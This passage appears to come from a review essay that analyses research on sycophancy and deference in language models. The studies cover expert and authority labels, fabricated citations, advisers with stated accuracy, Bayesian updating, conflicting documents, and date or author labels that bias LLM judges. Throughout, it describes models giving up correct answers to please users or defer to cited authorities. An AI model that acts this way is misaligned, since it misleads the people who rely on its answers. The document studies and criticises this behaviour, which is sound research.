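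A more basic objection is that a model may accept a user's claim without seeking approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim moved GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models about equally in both conditions, and the same claim from an apparently credible outside source moved them more. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy about facts is ordinary use of information in the prompt, with too much weight on the user's word. Training could also have made agreement a habit that persists even when the user won't see the answer, which this test would miss. Either way, entropy cannot distinguish approval-seeking from excessive trust, because both can occur at any level of uncertainty.

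### Questions that divide people

The questions in MUSE have answer keys, so a model that gives divided answers lacks knowledge or skill it needs to find the correct one. The results do not show whether models adopt a user's suggestion more often on contested questions. Suppose a model always says that the Cheesehead sentence is not derogatory. MUSE would put the question in the zero-entropy group and count any change of answer as pure sycophancy, although the suggestion might have brought to mind a reading that many Dutch raters share. Huang and Zhang similarly note that divided verdicts on their moral accounts show that an account is ambiguous for that model, not that it is ambiguous in itself. To separate ambiguity for the model from ambiguity in the question, researchers would need to measure human disagreement and model entropy on the same questions, including some that divide people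 but not the model.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) measured how often a model agreed with each of two opposing opinions, with 20 trials per opinion. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 95%. The figures were 100% and 10% on remote work, and 85% and 0% on vegetarianism, which is nearly as lopsided as its answers on the shape of the Earth. People disagree about pets, remote work and vegetarianism, but the model usually agreed with both sides only on pets. These topics may not be typical, but they suggest that a model can hold firmly to one side of a question that divides people.

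## When an expert disagrees

People have more reason to reconsider when an expert disagrees with them than when a stranger does. A model may therefore be right to change more answers when an expert disagrees, provided that most of the changes correct mistakes.

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested how models respond when an expert disagrees with them. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions: 890 about medicine, 299 about science and 800 about contracts. Each came with an excerpt that should settle it, such as the abstract of a medical paper. A model answered each question once, and Tang and Lin then asked it to reconsider that answer under three conditions. In the first, nobody disagreed. In the second, they told the model that another AI assistant had given the opposite answer. In the third, they added that this assistant specialised in the field. The other assistant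 gave no reasons for its answer.

| Model | Changed answers, no disagreement | Changed answers, anonymous disagreement | Changed answers, expert disagreement | Accuracy change after expert disagreement (points) | Part due to the expert label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.4% | 11.5% | 18.4% | −11.0 | −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.6% | 21.1% | 23.7% | −16.1 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.5% | 13.4% | 11.5% | −6.8 | +2.4 |
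| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 18.1% | 23.4% | −2.3 | −3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 13.0% | 18.0% | −1.9 | −0.9 |

Accuracy fell in all five models when an assistant labeled as a specialist disagreed with them, but the label did not always cause the drop. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell the most, and it fell about as much when the assistant was anonymous. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed fewer answers when the assistant was labeled as a specialist. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly more accurate when an anonymous assistant disagreed, but less accurate when the label was added.

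The label's effect also depends on what a model assumes about an unlabeled assistant. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 21.9% of its answers when the assistant was labeled a specialist, 19.3% when it was anonymous and only 8.1% when it was labeled as having "no special expertise". The model apparently treated an anonymous assistant almost as a specialist.

### When changing answers raises accuracy

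Suppose that a share *a* of a model's first answers is correct, and that it changes a share *h* of its correct answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always corrects it and changing a correct answer always spoils it. The model therefore gains (1 − a)b in accuracy and loses ah. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − a)b > ah, or b/h > a/(1 − a)

A model that is right half the time becomes more accurate if it changes its wrong answers at even a slightly higher rate than its correct ones. At 90% accuracy, the rate for wrong answers has to be more than nine times the rate for correct ones.

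GPT-4o-mini fell far short of this in a test where the expert also gave a short argument. Of its 244 first answers, 224 were correct (91.8%) and 20 were wrong. After the expert disagreed, it gave up 62 of the correct answers (27.7%) and corrected 14 of the wrong ones (70.0%), a net loss of 48 correct answers, or 19.7 percentage points. Its rate of correcting wrong answers was 2.5 times its rate of giving up correct ones. That ratio had to exceed 11.2 for accuracy to improve, because the model started with 11.2 correct answers for every wrong one.

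None of the five models in the main test reached its break-even ratio under expert disagreement. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in a smaller test of four newer models, mainly because it rarely changed its answers. It corrected four answers and spoiled three out of 249.

These losses don't show that the models trusted experts too much. The assistant in the experiment always took the opposite side, so it was right only when the model was wrong. For GPT-4o-mini that was 8% of the time, a terrible record for a specialist, and the model had no way of knowing it. A real expert would mostly object to wrong answers. Suppose an expert is right on 90% of questions, makes mistakes unrelated to the model's, and objects only when it disagrees. The expert would then object to 90% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones. If the model gave way to those objections at the same rates as before, its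 accuracy would change by

0.082 × 0.9 × 0.700 − 0.918 × 0.1 × 0.277 = 0.026

or a gain of 2.6 points. On these assumptions, listening to the expert would pay whenever the expert was right more than about 82% of the time. What the audit does show is that GPT-4o-mini could not reliably tell justified objections from unjustified ones, even with the relevant excerpt in front of it.

The models tended to defer more to a specialist described as more reliable. When Tang and Lin added that the specialist "may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. Mentioning that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly raised the share of changed answers in all five models they tested this way, though only two of the increases were statistically significant.

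### The same argument with and without the label

The prompts in the main test included filler sentences to make their lengths similar, and the amount of filler varied between conditions. Tang and Lin therefore also ran a test with no filler. The anonymous assistant and the specialist gave the same two-sentence argument, which GPT-4o-mini had written from the excerpt, and the prompts differed only in the sentence about specialisation.

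The label still raised the share of changed answers, by 4.8 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, 5.6 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.4 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models (GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8), it raised the share by between 1.2 and 2.4 points. None of these four increases was significant alone, but together they averaged 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.3. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly lost accuracy because of the label.

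The newer models were also much less affected by the arguments themselves. When the specialist argued for a wrong answer, GPT-4o-mini lost 28.1% of its correct answers and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 24.7%, compared with between 5.0% and 9.9% for the newer models. The models were not shown their own first answers, so this test measures how the argument affected a fresh decision more than how readily they would retract an earlier one.

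Tang and Lin also tried telling models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change. This worked well when the specialist gave no argument. Three commercial models gave up 76 correct answers instead of 171, and corrected 45 mistakes instead of 39. The instruction helped much less when the specialist gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up 20.2% of its correct answers instead of 24.7%, and the other six models showed no significant improvement. This may be because an argument about the excerpt makes the excerpt seem to support the change. The instruction would also help little with a contested question such as the Cheesehead sentence.

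### Are close decisions easier to change?

Tang and Lin left out medical questions with the answer "Maybe" and contract and science questions with the answer "Neutral". Their audit therefore provides some evidence about model uncertainty but little about contested questions or missing information.

Before the main test, a small model, usually Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question ten times. A question counted as high-confidence if more than 80% of the answers agreed, boundary if they split almost evenly, and medium if they fell in between. When an expert disagreed, the five models in the main test together changed 16.1% of their answers on high-confidence questions, 30.3% on medium ones and 29.9% on boundary ones.

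Models changed answers almost twice as often on questions that had divided the screening model, Llama 3.1 8B. But a question that divides Llama may be easy for Claude Sonnet 4, which could explain why the rate did not rise further between medium and boundary questions. More importantly, these figures cover only expert disagreement, so they do not show that the expert label itself matters more under uncertainty. Models might also change more answers on the questions that divided Llama when an anonymous assistant disagrees, or when nobody does. High-confidence questions still accounted for 1,267 of the 1,887 changed answers, because most questions were in that group.

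Tang and Lin could also measure how strongly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the two models they ran themselves, preferred yes to no. They used a score similar to log-odds, with zero meaning no preference. After expert disagreement, Llama's median distance from zero was 1.43 when it had changed its answer and 2.50 when it had not. For Mistral, the distances were 5.29 and 12.04. Scores were therefore closer to zero when the models changed their answers, but they were measured after the disagreement, so they mix the model's initial uncertainty with the effect of the cue. In 63.2% of Llama's reversals, the score still favoured the original answer, and the model had picked the less likely one by chance.

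Llama's score moved toward the opposing answer by an average of 0.17 when the model reconsidered alone, 1.15 after anonymous disagreement and 1.68 after expert disagreement. This suggests that the expert label added roughly 0.5. Researchers would need to compare these movements at different starting scores to find out whether the label adds more when a model is uncertain.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results. Guo and colleagues found that expert wording mattered more under uncertainty for some models but not others. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) compared kinds of claim instead. More authoritative sources moved all four models toward clearly false claims. On claims that were merely overstated, which leave more room for disagreement, greater authority made only Qwen more receptive. On absolutist claims, the models moved further away as the source became more authoritative.

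### Students, physicians, friends and other models

The wording of an expert label can affect how often a model changes its answer. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) kept the trivia question and the wrong answer the same and varied only how the source was described. Every open model it tested changed the fewest answers for a hedged source and the most for a verified one.

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line in which someone endorsed an answer. The endorsers had real ranks, which in medicine were first-year medical student, third-year student, chief resident and board-certified physician. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B scored 54.3% on one of the medical exams without an endorsement. A wrong endorsement lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when it came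 from the first-year student, 3.3 from the third-year student, 9.3 from the resident and 35.6 from the physician. A correct endorsement from the physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points.

It makes sense to trust a physician more than a first-year student. Trusting a physician much more than a chief resident is harder to justify, because a chief resident is already a qualified doctor and probably does nearly as well on exam questions. This is only a suspicion without figures for how often each is right.

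Mammen and colleagues also found that models changed their answers most readily in mathematics, which the researchers consider the most objective subject they tested. The models had to choose an option without writing out any working, and they scored only 18% to 36%, when random guessing would score about 20%. They were mostly guessing, even though the questions had definite answers.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared the influence of experts, friends and other language models. They told four models that up to nine members of one of these groups had all given the same yes-or-no answer, which was correct half the time. The questions came from BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgments). The table shows how often the models gave the same answer as a group of nine when the group was wrong.

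| Questions | Accuracy without a group | Matched wrong experts | Matched wrong language models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88–90% | 36.5% | 16.0% | 20.5 |
| StrategyQA | 89–96% | 39.0% | 15.5% | 23.5 |
| ETHICS | 62–87% | 63.9% | 38.7% | 25.2 |

Groups of friends had about the same influence as groups of language models. Experts had more influence than language models, but the difference grew only from 20.5 to 25.2 points on moral questions, which Bajaj and Tiganj describe as more ambiguous. Measured alone, the experts' influence seems to grow much more, partly because the models made more mistakes on moral questions even without a group, and each such mistake counts as a match with a wrong group. Comparing experts with language models largely removes this problem.

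Even this small growth may come from comparing raw rates. When converted to log-odds, the rates in the table differ between experts and language models by 1.10 on BoolQ, 1.25 on StrategyQA and 1.03 on ETHICS. The expert label thus had about the same influence on all three, as we would expect if ambiguity did not affect it. However, these differences are between overall rates and may hide variation between individual questions.

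Bajaj and Tiganj directly measured log-odds for Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ. Nine wrong experts moved them by 7.97 toward the wrong answer, compared with 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. A shift of 7.97 would be justified if the nine experts were independent and each was right about 71% of the time, which is a modest estimate of an expert's accuracy on questions about a short passage. The experts in the experiment were no more accurate than chance, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

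In a second experiment, the tested model was given opposite answers from a person and another language model. When the person was an expert and the tested model changed its original answer, it switched to the expert's answer 91% of the time on BoolQ and 95% on StrategyQA. The rate was lower, at 81%, on the moral questions in ETHICS, perhaps because it is less clear who counts as an expert on them. When the person was a friend, the tested model usually sided with the other language model.

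### Citations as a sign of authority

Like an author's name on an essay, a citation attaches authority to a claim. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) introduced AuthorityBench, a test that combines true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, each naming an author, a publication and a year. A smaller language model judged the accuracy of seven models' responses, using labels marking which claims were true.

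Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims in every model, by between 3.2 percentage points (DeepSeek V3.2) and 22.3 (Llama 3.1 8B). Khurana and colleagues attribute this to pressure from authority, but a citation that supports a true claim should make a deferential model more likely to accept it. In Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, the citations also lowered errors on false claims. This would happen if the models had become more inclined to reject claims whether or not they were true, which looks more like suspicion than deference. Such suspicion is reasonable, but a bad citation is not evidence that the claim is false.

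A made-up citation to a leading journal had about the same effect as one to an obscure journal, whereas the ranks in Mammen and colleagues' experiment did make a difference. Older citations caused slightly more errors than recent ones, by at most two points.

Errors rose least on legal claims and most on general knowledge. Every legal claim in the test had a definite label, so this result does not show that legal ambiguity protects models. The general claims were short factual statements based on Wikipedia, so the result also does not fit the idea that authority matters most on ambiguous questions. Whether a citation comes from the same field as the claim may matter more than ambiguity. Half of the citations came from a different field, and in all seven models these caused more errors on legal claims than legal citations did.

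### People and familiar topics

An experiment with people is even more direct evidence against a simple link between ambiguity and influence. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) created FrameRef, a collection of factual claims that a language model reworded in five ways. For example, a claim about the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan's birthplace might refer to an unnamed authority, mention wide agreement, or use emotional, sensational or prestigious language. References to authority and agreement are cues, and emotional and sensational language is framing.

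De Lima and colleagues asked 120 people to judge, without looking anything up, whether such claims were accurate, and then to rate their confidence and their familiarity with the topic. Across 2,400 judgments, the wording affected how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no clear effect on true ones.

On unfamiliar topics, people accepted between 44% and 57% of the false claims whatever the wording, which was not significantly different from chance. On familiar topics, they accepted 78% of false claims with emotional wording, 73% with prestigious wording and 66% with the original wording. Emotional wording therefore raised acceptance by 12 percentage points on familiar topics but made no difference on unfamiliar ones, where its effect should have been largest if wording had most influence on people who knew least. Perhaps a vivid description persuades people only when it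 fits something they already know.

De Lima and colleagues compared each version with chance instead of with the original wording, which weakens this evidence. On familiar topics, people accepted even the original false claims more often than chance, so framing doesn't explain the whole increase. Participants also rated their familiarity with each topic after judging the claim, and deciding that a claim was true may have made its topic feel more familiar.

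## Whether models give outside evidence the right weight

Most of the experiments on majorities and experts did not tell models how often the other participants were right, so nobody could say how much the models should have changed their answers. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, Zhong's team stated the accuracy of every source, so the correct response can be calculated.

Nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, played a clinician, a criminal defence lawyer and an investment analyst. In the medical task, a patient had either appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis (a disease of the lower bowel), with equal probability. The model saw one private signal, a symptom, and the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, some human and some AI. Each of these sources pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time. The legal task had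 the same structure, but the choice was between acquittal and conviction, and each source was right 55% of the time. In the investment task, each source was right 70% of the time. Models reasoned step by step, chose an answer and gave a confidence between 50 and 100. Each model went through 52 cases per task, three times.

Suppose a symptom points to appendicitis, but three clinicians independently diagnose diverticulitis. If the symptom and the clinicians are each right two times out of three, each doubles the odds of the disease it supports. The three diagnoses multiply the odds of diverticulitis by eight and the symptom halves them, for odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. In the legal task, each source multiplies the odds by only 0.55/0.45 = 1.22, so the same three-to-one split justifies only 60% confidence.

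The researchers estimated a decision weight for each kind of source from the models' choices and confidence. A weight of one means a source moved the log-odds exactly as far as its stated accuracy warrants. A weight above one means the model treats the source as more accurate than the prompt says, and a weight below one means it treats the source as less accurate. The last column of the table shows the accuracy that would justify the advisers' weights.

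| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight of private signal | Weight of human advisers | Weight of AI advisers | Accuracy that would justify the advisers' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 58% |
| Medicine | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 65% |

In medicine and investment, the models gave every source too little weight. In law, they gave advisers more than 1.5 times the weight they should have, and gave the private signal too little. The pattern was similar when the private signal and the advisers cancelled out. In those cases, models sided with the private signal 61% of the time in investment, 54% in medicine and 40% in law, though with wide variation. The researchers conclude that high uncertainty makes models rely too much on the crowd.

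### What changed at 55%

The experiment tested each accuracy level in a different subject, so it can't separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of asking about law. The private signal in the legal task was either a lack of direct evidence or the presence of circumstantial evidence, and a model may treat either as stronger or weaker than the accuracy stated in the prompt implies. The other two tasks suggest that subject or wording matters. Their stated accuracies were almost the same, at 66.7% and 70%, yet the private signal had a weight of 0.57 in medicine and 0.85 in investment.

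A weight of 1.55 is also a smaller error than it sounds, because a signal with 55% accuracy should have so little influence that slight overconfidence produces a large weight. A model that sees one such signal and reports a round 60% has doubled the signal's weight. In the legal task, the models reported 57%, 61% and 68% on average when the correct confidence was 55%, 60% and 65%. They were further off in the investment task, reporting 6 to 7 points too little.

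The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. As the stated accuracy rose from 55% to 70%, the accuracy that the models acted on rose only from 58% to 65%. A model that adjusts too little for the stated figure, and treats most advisers as right about 60% of the time, will overweight poor advisers and underweight good ones without any change in how it reasons. This does not explain why, in law, the models gave advisers more weight than an equally accurate private signal. That difference is better evidence that the models treated law differently.

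Varying the accuracy within a single subject avoids this confusion. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, using questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two latitudes, then learned what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. Kumaran and colleagues calculated the correct update from the first model's initial confidence. Opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice 1.095 times. Models can therefore overweight advice on a plain factual subject, and whether the advice contradicts them makes a large difference. Telling them to reason correctly may not be enough, since large models in the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human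 Persuasion Games* (2026) roughly followed Bayes' rule but still deviated from it when told to apply it.

### Is too much weight a sign of social pressure?

Zhong's team describes the overweighting in law as "normative-like", borrowing Deutsch and Gerard's term for conformity to what other people expect. But a weight above one shows only that a source had too much influence, and a model could overestimate a source for many reasons. Nobody in the prompt was going to approve or disapprove of the model's verdict. The models also gave human and AI advisers nearly identical weights, which would be surprising if they were responding to social pressure from people.

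The method comes from *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016), which varied the rank of the people giving evidence but not their stated accuracy. Students played an assistant physician and saw diagnoses by other assistants or by the medical director. When the evidence was evenly balanced, they followed their own symptom 57% of the time if only assistants had given diagnoses. This fell to 39% when the director disagreed with the symptom and rose to 67% when the director agreed. The director's rank changed their decisions even though it gave them no extra information, at least if they believed the stated accuracy.

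An experiment with 60 people on a medical task similar to the models' shows that the label "normative" can be misleading. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) estimated weights of 1.41 for the symptom, 1.00 for human advisers and 0.87 for AI advisers. People overweighted the symptom, which can't exert social pressure, so overweighting alone isn't evidence of such pressure. The researchers use "normative" for the difference between equally accurate human and AI advisers. By that standard, the language models showed no normative influence in any of the three tasks.

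In a second experiment, which used only the medical task, 50 people saw advisers whose accuracy ranged from 56% to 99%. The weights fell to 0.72 for the symptom and 0.30 for each kind of adviser. This analysis estimated one weight across all levels of accuracy, so it doesn't show whether people overweight the least accurate advisers. Repeating the experiment with language models, estimating a weight at each level and varying whether the advisers would see the model's answer, could test both the effect of uncertainty and the normative explanation.

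### Using a model's own beliefs as the standard

For most real questions, no prompt can truthfully state how often an adviser is right. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, instead check whether a model's beliefs fit together. They ask a model for the probability of an outcome X, then for the probability of some piece of evidence E if X is true and if X is false. By Bayes' rule, these three numbers determine how probable X should be once the model knows E:

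P*(X|E) = P(E|X)P(X) / [P(E|X)P(X) + P(E|not X)(1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40% chance of ending in agreement. It also estimates that sellers offer free delivery in 60% of negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. After learning that the seller has offered free delivery, the model should raise its estimate of the chance of agreement to 57%. A model that answers 65% has over-updated by 8 percentage points, and one that answers 45% has under-updated by 12.

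Atwell and colleagues ask for this final probability in three ways. One version mentions nobody's opinion, another adds that a named third person believes X will happen, and the last replaces that person with "I". The version with the third person is a control, because anyone's belief may carry some information. Only the extra shift caused by the user's belief counts as a response to the user in particular.

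Two metrics measure the effect, and neither requires knowing how the negotiation ended. The descriptive metric is the change in log-odds between versions. If the model says 65% when the opinion is the third person's and 75% when it is the user's, the shift is 0.48. The normative metric, which judges the model against a standard of reasoning, is the change in the typical distance between its answer and P*. If the model says 65% when nobody gives an opinion and 75% when the user does, its error grows from 8 points to 18.

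The three tasks are ambiguous in different ways. Predicting how a conversation ends from part of the transcript involves missing information, while judging whether an act in a short story is moral involves a question people often disagree about. Judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable involves both, and the evidence E in that task is the country where the behaviour takes place. The main results combine the three tasks, so they do not show which kind of ambiguity makes a model more open to the user's opinion.

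All six models that Atwell and colleagues report on shifted further toward the user's belief than toward the third person's, but by very different amounts. The additional shift was 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B, enough to move a 50% estimate to 76%. In GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 it was about 0.07, which would move the same estimate by less than two percentage points. The third person's opinion alone moved GPT-4o-mini by 0.32, and without this control, researchers would have attributed that shift to sycophancy too.

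The user's belief generally increased a model's error when the model had over-updated on the evidence, and reduced the error when it had under-updated. For GPT-4o-mini, the error rose by 9.7 points in the first case and fell by 10.4 in the second. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason, since the user's belief happens to push a cautious model in the direction the evidence should have pushed it. Much of this pattern is arithmetic, because the user always favours X, and raising an estimate that is already too high can only make it worse. The more informative result is the overall change in error across all cases, which ranged from −3.2 to +5.9 points depending on the model. The models already had errors of 20 to 45 points before the user expressed an opinion, so most of their inconsistency did not come from the user.

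The normative metric also gives the user's belief no weight, because P* depends only on E. A user who is taking part in the negotiation may well know something that the transcript leaves out. In that case, a model that moves toward the user's view is reasoning well, but its measured error rises. The comparison with a third person has a similar weakness because it treats the user and a stranger as equally well informed. The normative metric also checks only whether a model's beliefs are consistent, so a model with absurd beliefs about negotiations would have no error if those beliefs agreed with each other.

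### Documents that contradict a model's answer

Unlike a cue, a document contains evidence on the question itself, but a model still has to weigh that evidence against the answer it would give without it. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, gave six models 1,294 factual questions, each with a relevant text, and altered the answer in the text by varying amounts. Without a text, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when the text gave that figure, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the text gave 300 mg.

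When GPT-4o was right and the text was wrong, it followed the text 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. When the models were wrong and the text was right, both followed it about 90% of the time. Models were less likely to adopt a text's answer the further it was from their own and the more confident they had been. For each 10-point rise in the probability of the original answer, adoption fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the topic.

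Both tendencies are sensible, since a wildly different figure is more likely to be a misprint and a confident answer is more likely to be right. But the effect of confidence seems too weak. Even at the steepest rate, going from no confidence to complete confidence would make a model only 45 percentage points less likely to adopt the text's answer. Wu and colleagues tried a simple correction based on the probabilities the model gave its answers. It kept the original answer if its probability ranked higher among original answers than the new answer's did among answers given with a text. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, so the model's probabilities held useful information that its answers did not reflect. The correction also raised the rate at which GPT-4o rejected correct texts from 2.1% to 8.5%, which would matter more in ordinary use, where far fewer texts are wrong.

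The wording of the instructions explains some of the deference. The standard prompt told models to use the text to answer the question. When the prompt instead invited GPT-4 to use reasonable judgment based on what it knew, it relied less on the text and gave more weight to its own confidence.

### How much of its own view a model keeps

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, separate two things that *ClashEval* measures together: how strongly new information pushes a model, and how much of its earlier view the model keeps. They compare the probabilities of a proposed answer and the correct one before and after somebody proposes it, and describe the change as

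final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + t

where t is the push toward the proposed answer and w is the prior weight. Under Bayes' rule w is one, because new evidence adds to what a model already believed and does not erase any of it. In nine models doing multi-step arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. The models kept more of their earlier view when a user proposed the answer (0.30 to 0.85) than when a tool such as a calculator did (0 to 0.44).

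A low prior weight causes the largest errors when a model is confident, which is the opposite of what the simplest version of the ambiguity hypothesis would lead us to expect. For example, suppose a model with a prior weight of 0.5 meets an opposing cue worth 70% and gives the cue itself the correct push. If the model starts at 50%, it has no earlier preference to lose and correctly ends at 30%, which changes its answer. If it starts at 95%, it should end at 89% but falls to 65%, so it keeps its answer but loses far too much confidence in it.

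It is harder to judge whether the push t is also too large. It was between 7 and 36 on the log-odds scale, compared with the 0.847 that a 70% cue justifies on a two-option question. A larger push is justified here because a faulty calculator could display any of thousands of numbers, so it is unlikely to display a particular wrong number by chance. If a source is right 90% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 1,000 wrong values, the correct push is about 9. Pushes well above that are hard to justify unless the source is almost never wrong.

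Wrong answers persuaded models more if the models already leaned toward them. Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common mistake on each problem, then compared it with other wrong values about as far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own typical mistake 65.4% of the time and the other values 6.4% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters adopted their typical mistakes 99% of the time and the other values roughly 65% of the time. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that models switch more readily to options they had often picked themselves.

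This is sensible, but it becomes a problem when the source tends to make the same mistakes as the model. If both learned from similar text, their agreement on a wrong answer is weak evidence for it, and a model that treats the agreement as independent confirmation will become more certain of its error. Before anyone proposed the typical mistake, the model already assigned it a higher probability than the correct answer on at least 77% of the problems in this comparison.

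When the same message appeared twice, models correctly gave the repetition little weight. But they also discounted a second, different message that supported the same answer, which should have counted in full if its source was independent.

### When relying on a cue is sound

On a question with two possible answers, a model should adopt an independent adviser's answer if the adviser is more likely to be right than the model is. For example, a model that is 52% sure of its answer should switch if an adviser who is right 55% of the time disagrees, but it should then be only 53% sure of the new answer. If it reports 70% confidence, it was right to switch but gave the adviser far too much weight.

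In Kawada and Kellis's results, the benefit of outside evidence depended heavily on what the model could do alone. On problems that models almost never solved unaided, even a wrong value close to the truth raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that they usually solved, a similar value reduced the share from 76.3% to 22.4%. For a source that was right 80% of the time, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points compared with consulting it only when it helped, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points. A model that can't tell which problems it is good at would therefore do better to always consult such a source than to never consult it.

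Reliance is clearly excessive when a model adopts an answer that it has the means to reject. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles in which a set of true-or-false values has to satisfy a list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution to such a puzzle is much easier than finding one. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when it was asked only to check them, but adopted every one when somebody proposed them as answers. Each of the twelve models adopted between 93% and 100% of the solutions it had rejected in a separate check. A model that is unsure how to solve the puzzle has reason to consider a proposed solution, but not to accept one that fails the check, however accurate its source is said to be.

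On a contested question, a model may have no way to check the answer or to know how accurate a source is. A specialist's view that the Cheesehead sentence is derogatory can still be evidence about something definite, such as how many Dutch readers would take offence, and the model could weight it on that basis. But if the dispute is over how many readers must be offended for a sentence to count as derogatory, the specialist's record of predicting offence doesn't determine how far the model should move towards the specialist's view.

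## Comparing two texts: order, date and author labels

An LLM judge is a language model used to rate, compare or decide on material, often the output of other language models. In pairwise judging, it reads a question and two responses and picks the better one. Many of these comparisons, such as which of two stories is better, have no reference answer (an answer that researchers treat as correct when scoring), so researchers can't count mistakes. They can still change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether it does.

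The label-swap test uses two prompts. In one, Response 1 is dated 2025 and Response 2 is dated 1950. The other keeps the responses in the same order but swaps the dates. A judge that ignores the dates will pick the same response both times. Because the order stays the same, a preference for whichever response comes first does not count as an effect of the date.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a dataset named after the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. Besides the dates, it tried labels attributing a response to a human expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. All the labels were invented. A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues,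 2026), tested six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education.

Both studies define the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap, but the figures they report are net changes. For example, GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, which they report as a shift of 30 points. The net figure can understate the number of changes. If 35 verdicts in 100 moved toward the newer answer and 5 moved toward the older one, the shift would be 30 points even though 40 verdicts had changed. An advantage of the net figure is that chance changes tend to cancel out.

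### Explanations and stories

The table shows how many points the date labels in the 2026 study shifted each judge toward the newer text. The figure for Claude 3 Haiku on ELI5 is an upper limit, the largest shift that any label caused on that dataset.

| Judge | Explanations (ELI5) | Stories (LitBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 31 |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 29 |
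| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | at most 51 | 71 |

Across all labels and judges, the average shift was 23 points on stories and 18 on explanations. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that open-ended tasks amplify the effect of labels. The results for date labels don't fit that conclusion, because five of the six judges shifted more on explanations. Three of those five differences are six points or less and could be due to chance, since there were only 100 pairs, but the differences for GPT-4o and Llama are larger. In the 2025 experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash also shifted more on explanations (16 points) than on stories (4 points).

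Labels that attributed one text to a human and the other to a language model had the opposite pattern. They shifted GPT-4o toward the "human" text by 6 points on explanations and 16 on stories. The corresponding shifts were 7 and 25 points for Qwen, 6 and 11 for Llama, and 6 and 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Education labels also had very large effects on some judges' views of stories, with Qwen favouring the "educated" author by 74 points. The average for each dataset therefore depends heavily on which labels the researchers included.

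The date label shifted GPT-4o's choices more on explanations than on stories, even when the shift is measured in log-odds (1.27 compared with 0.76). Percentages alone could understate the label's effect on stories, because GPT-4o favored the first story whichever date it had, picking it 77% of the time with the newer date and 61% with the older one.

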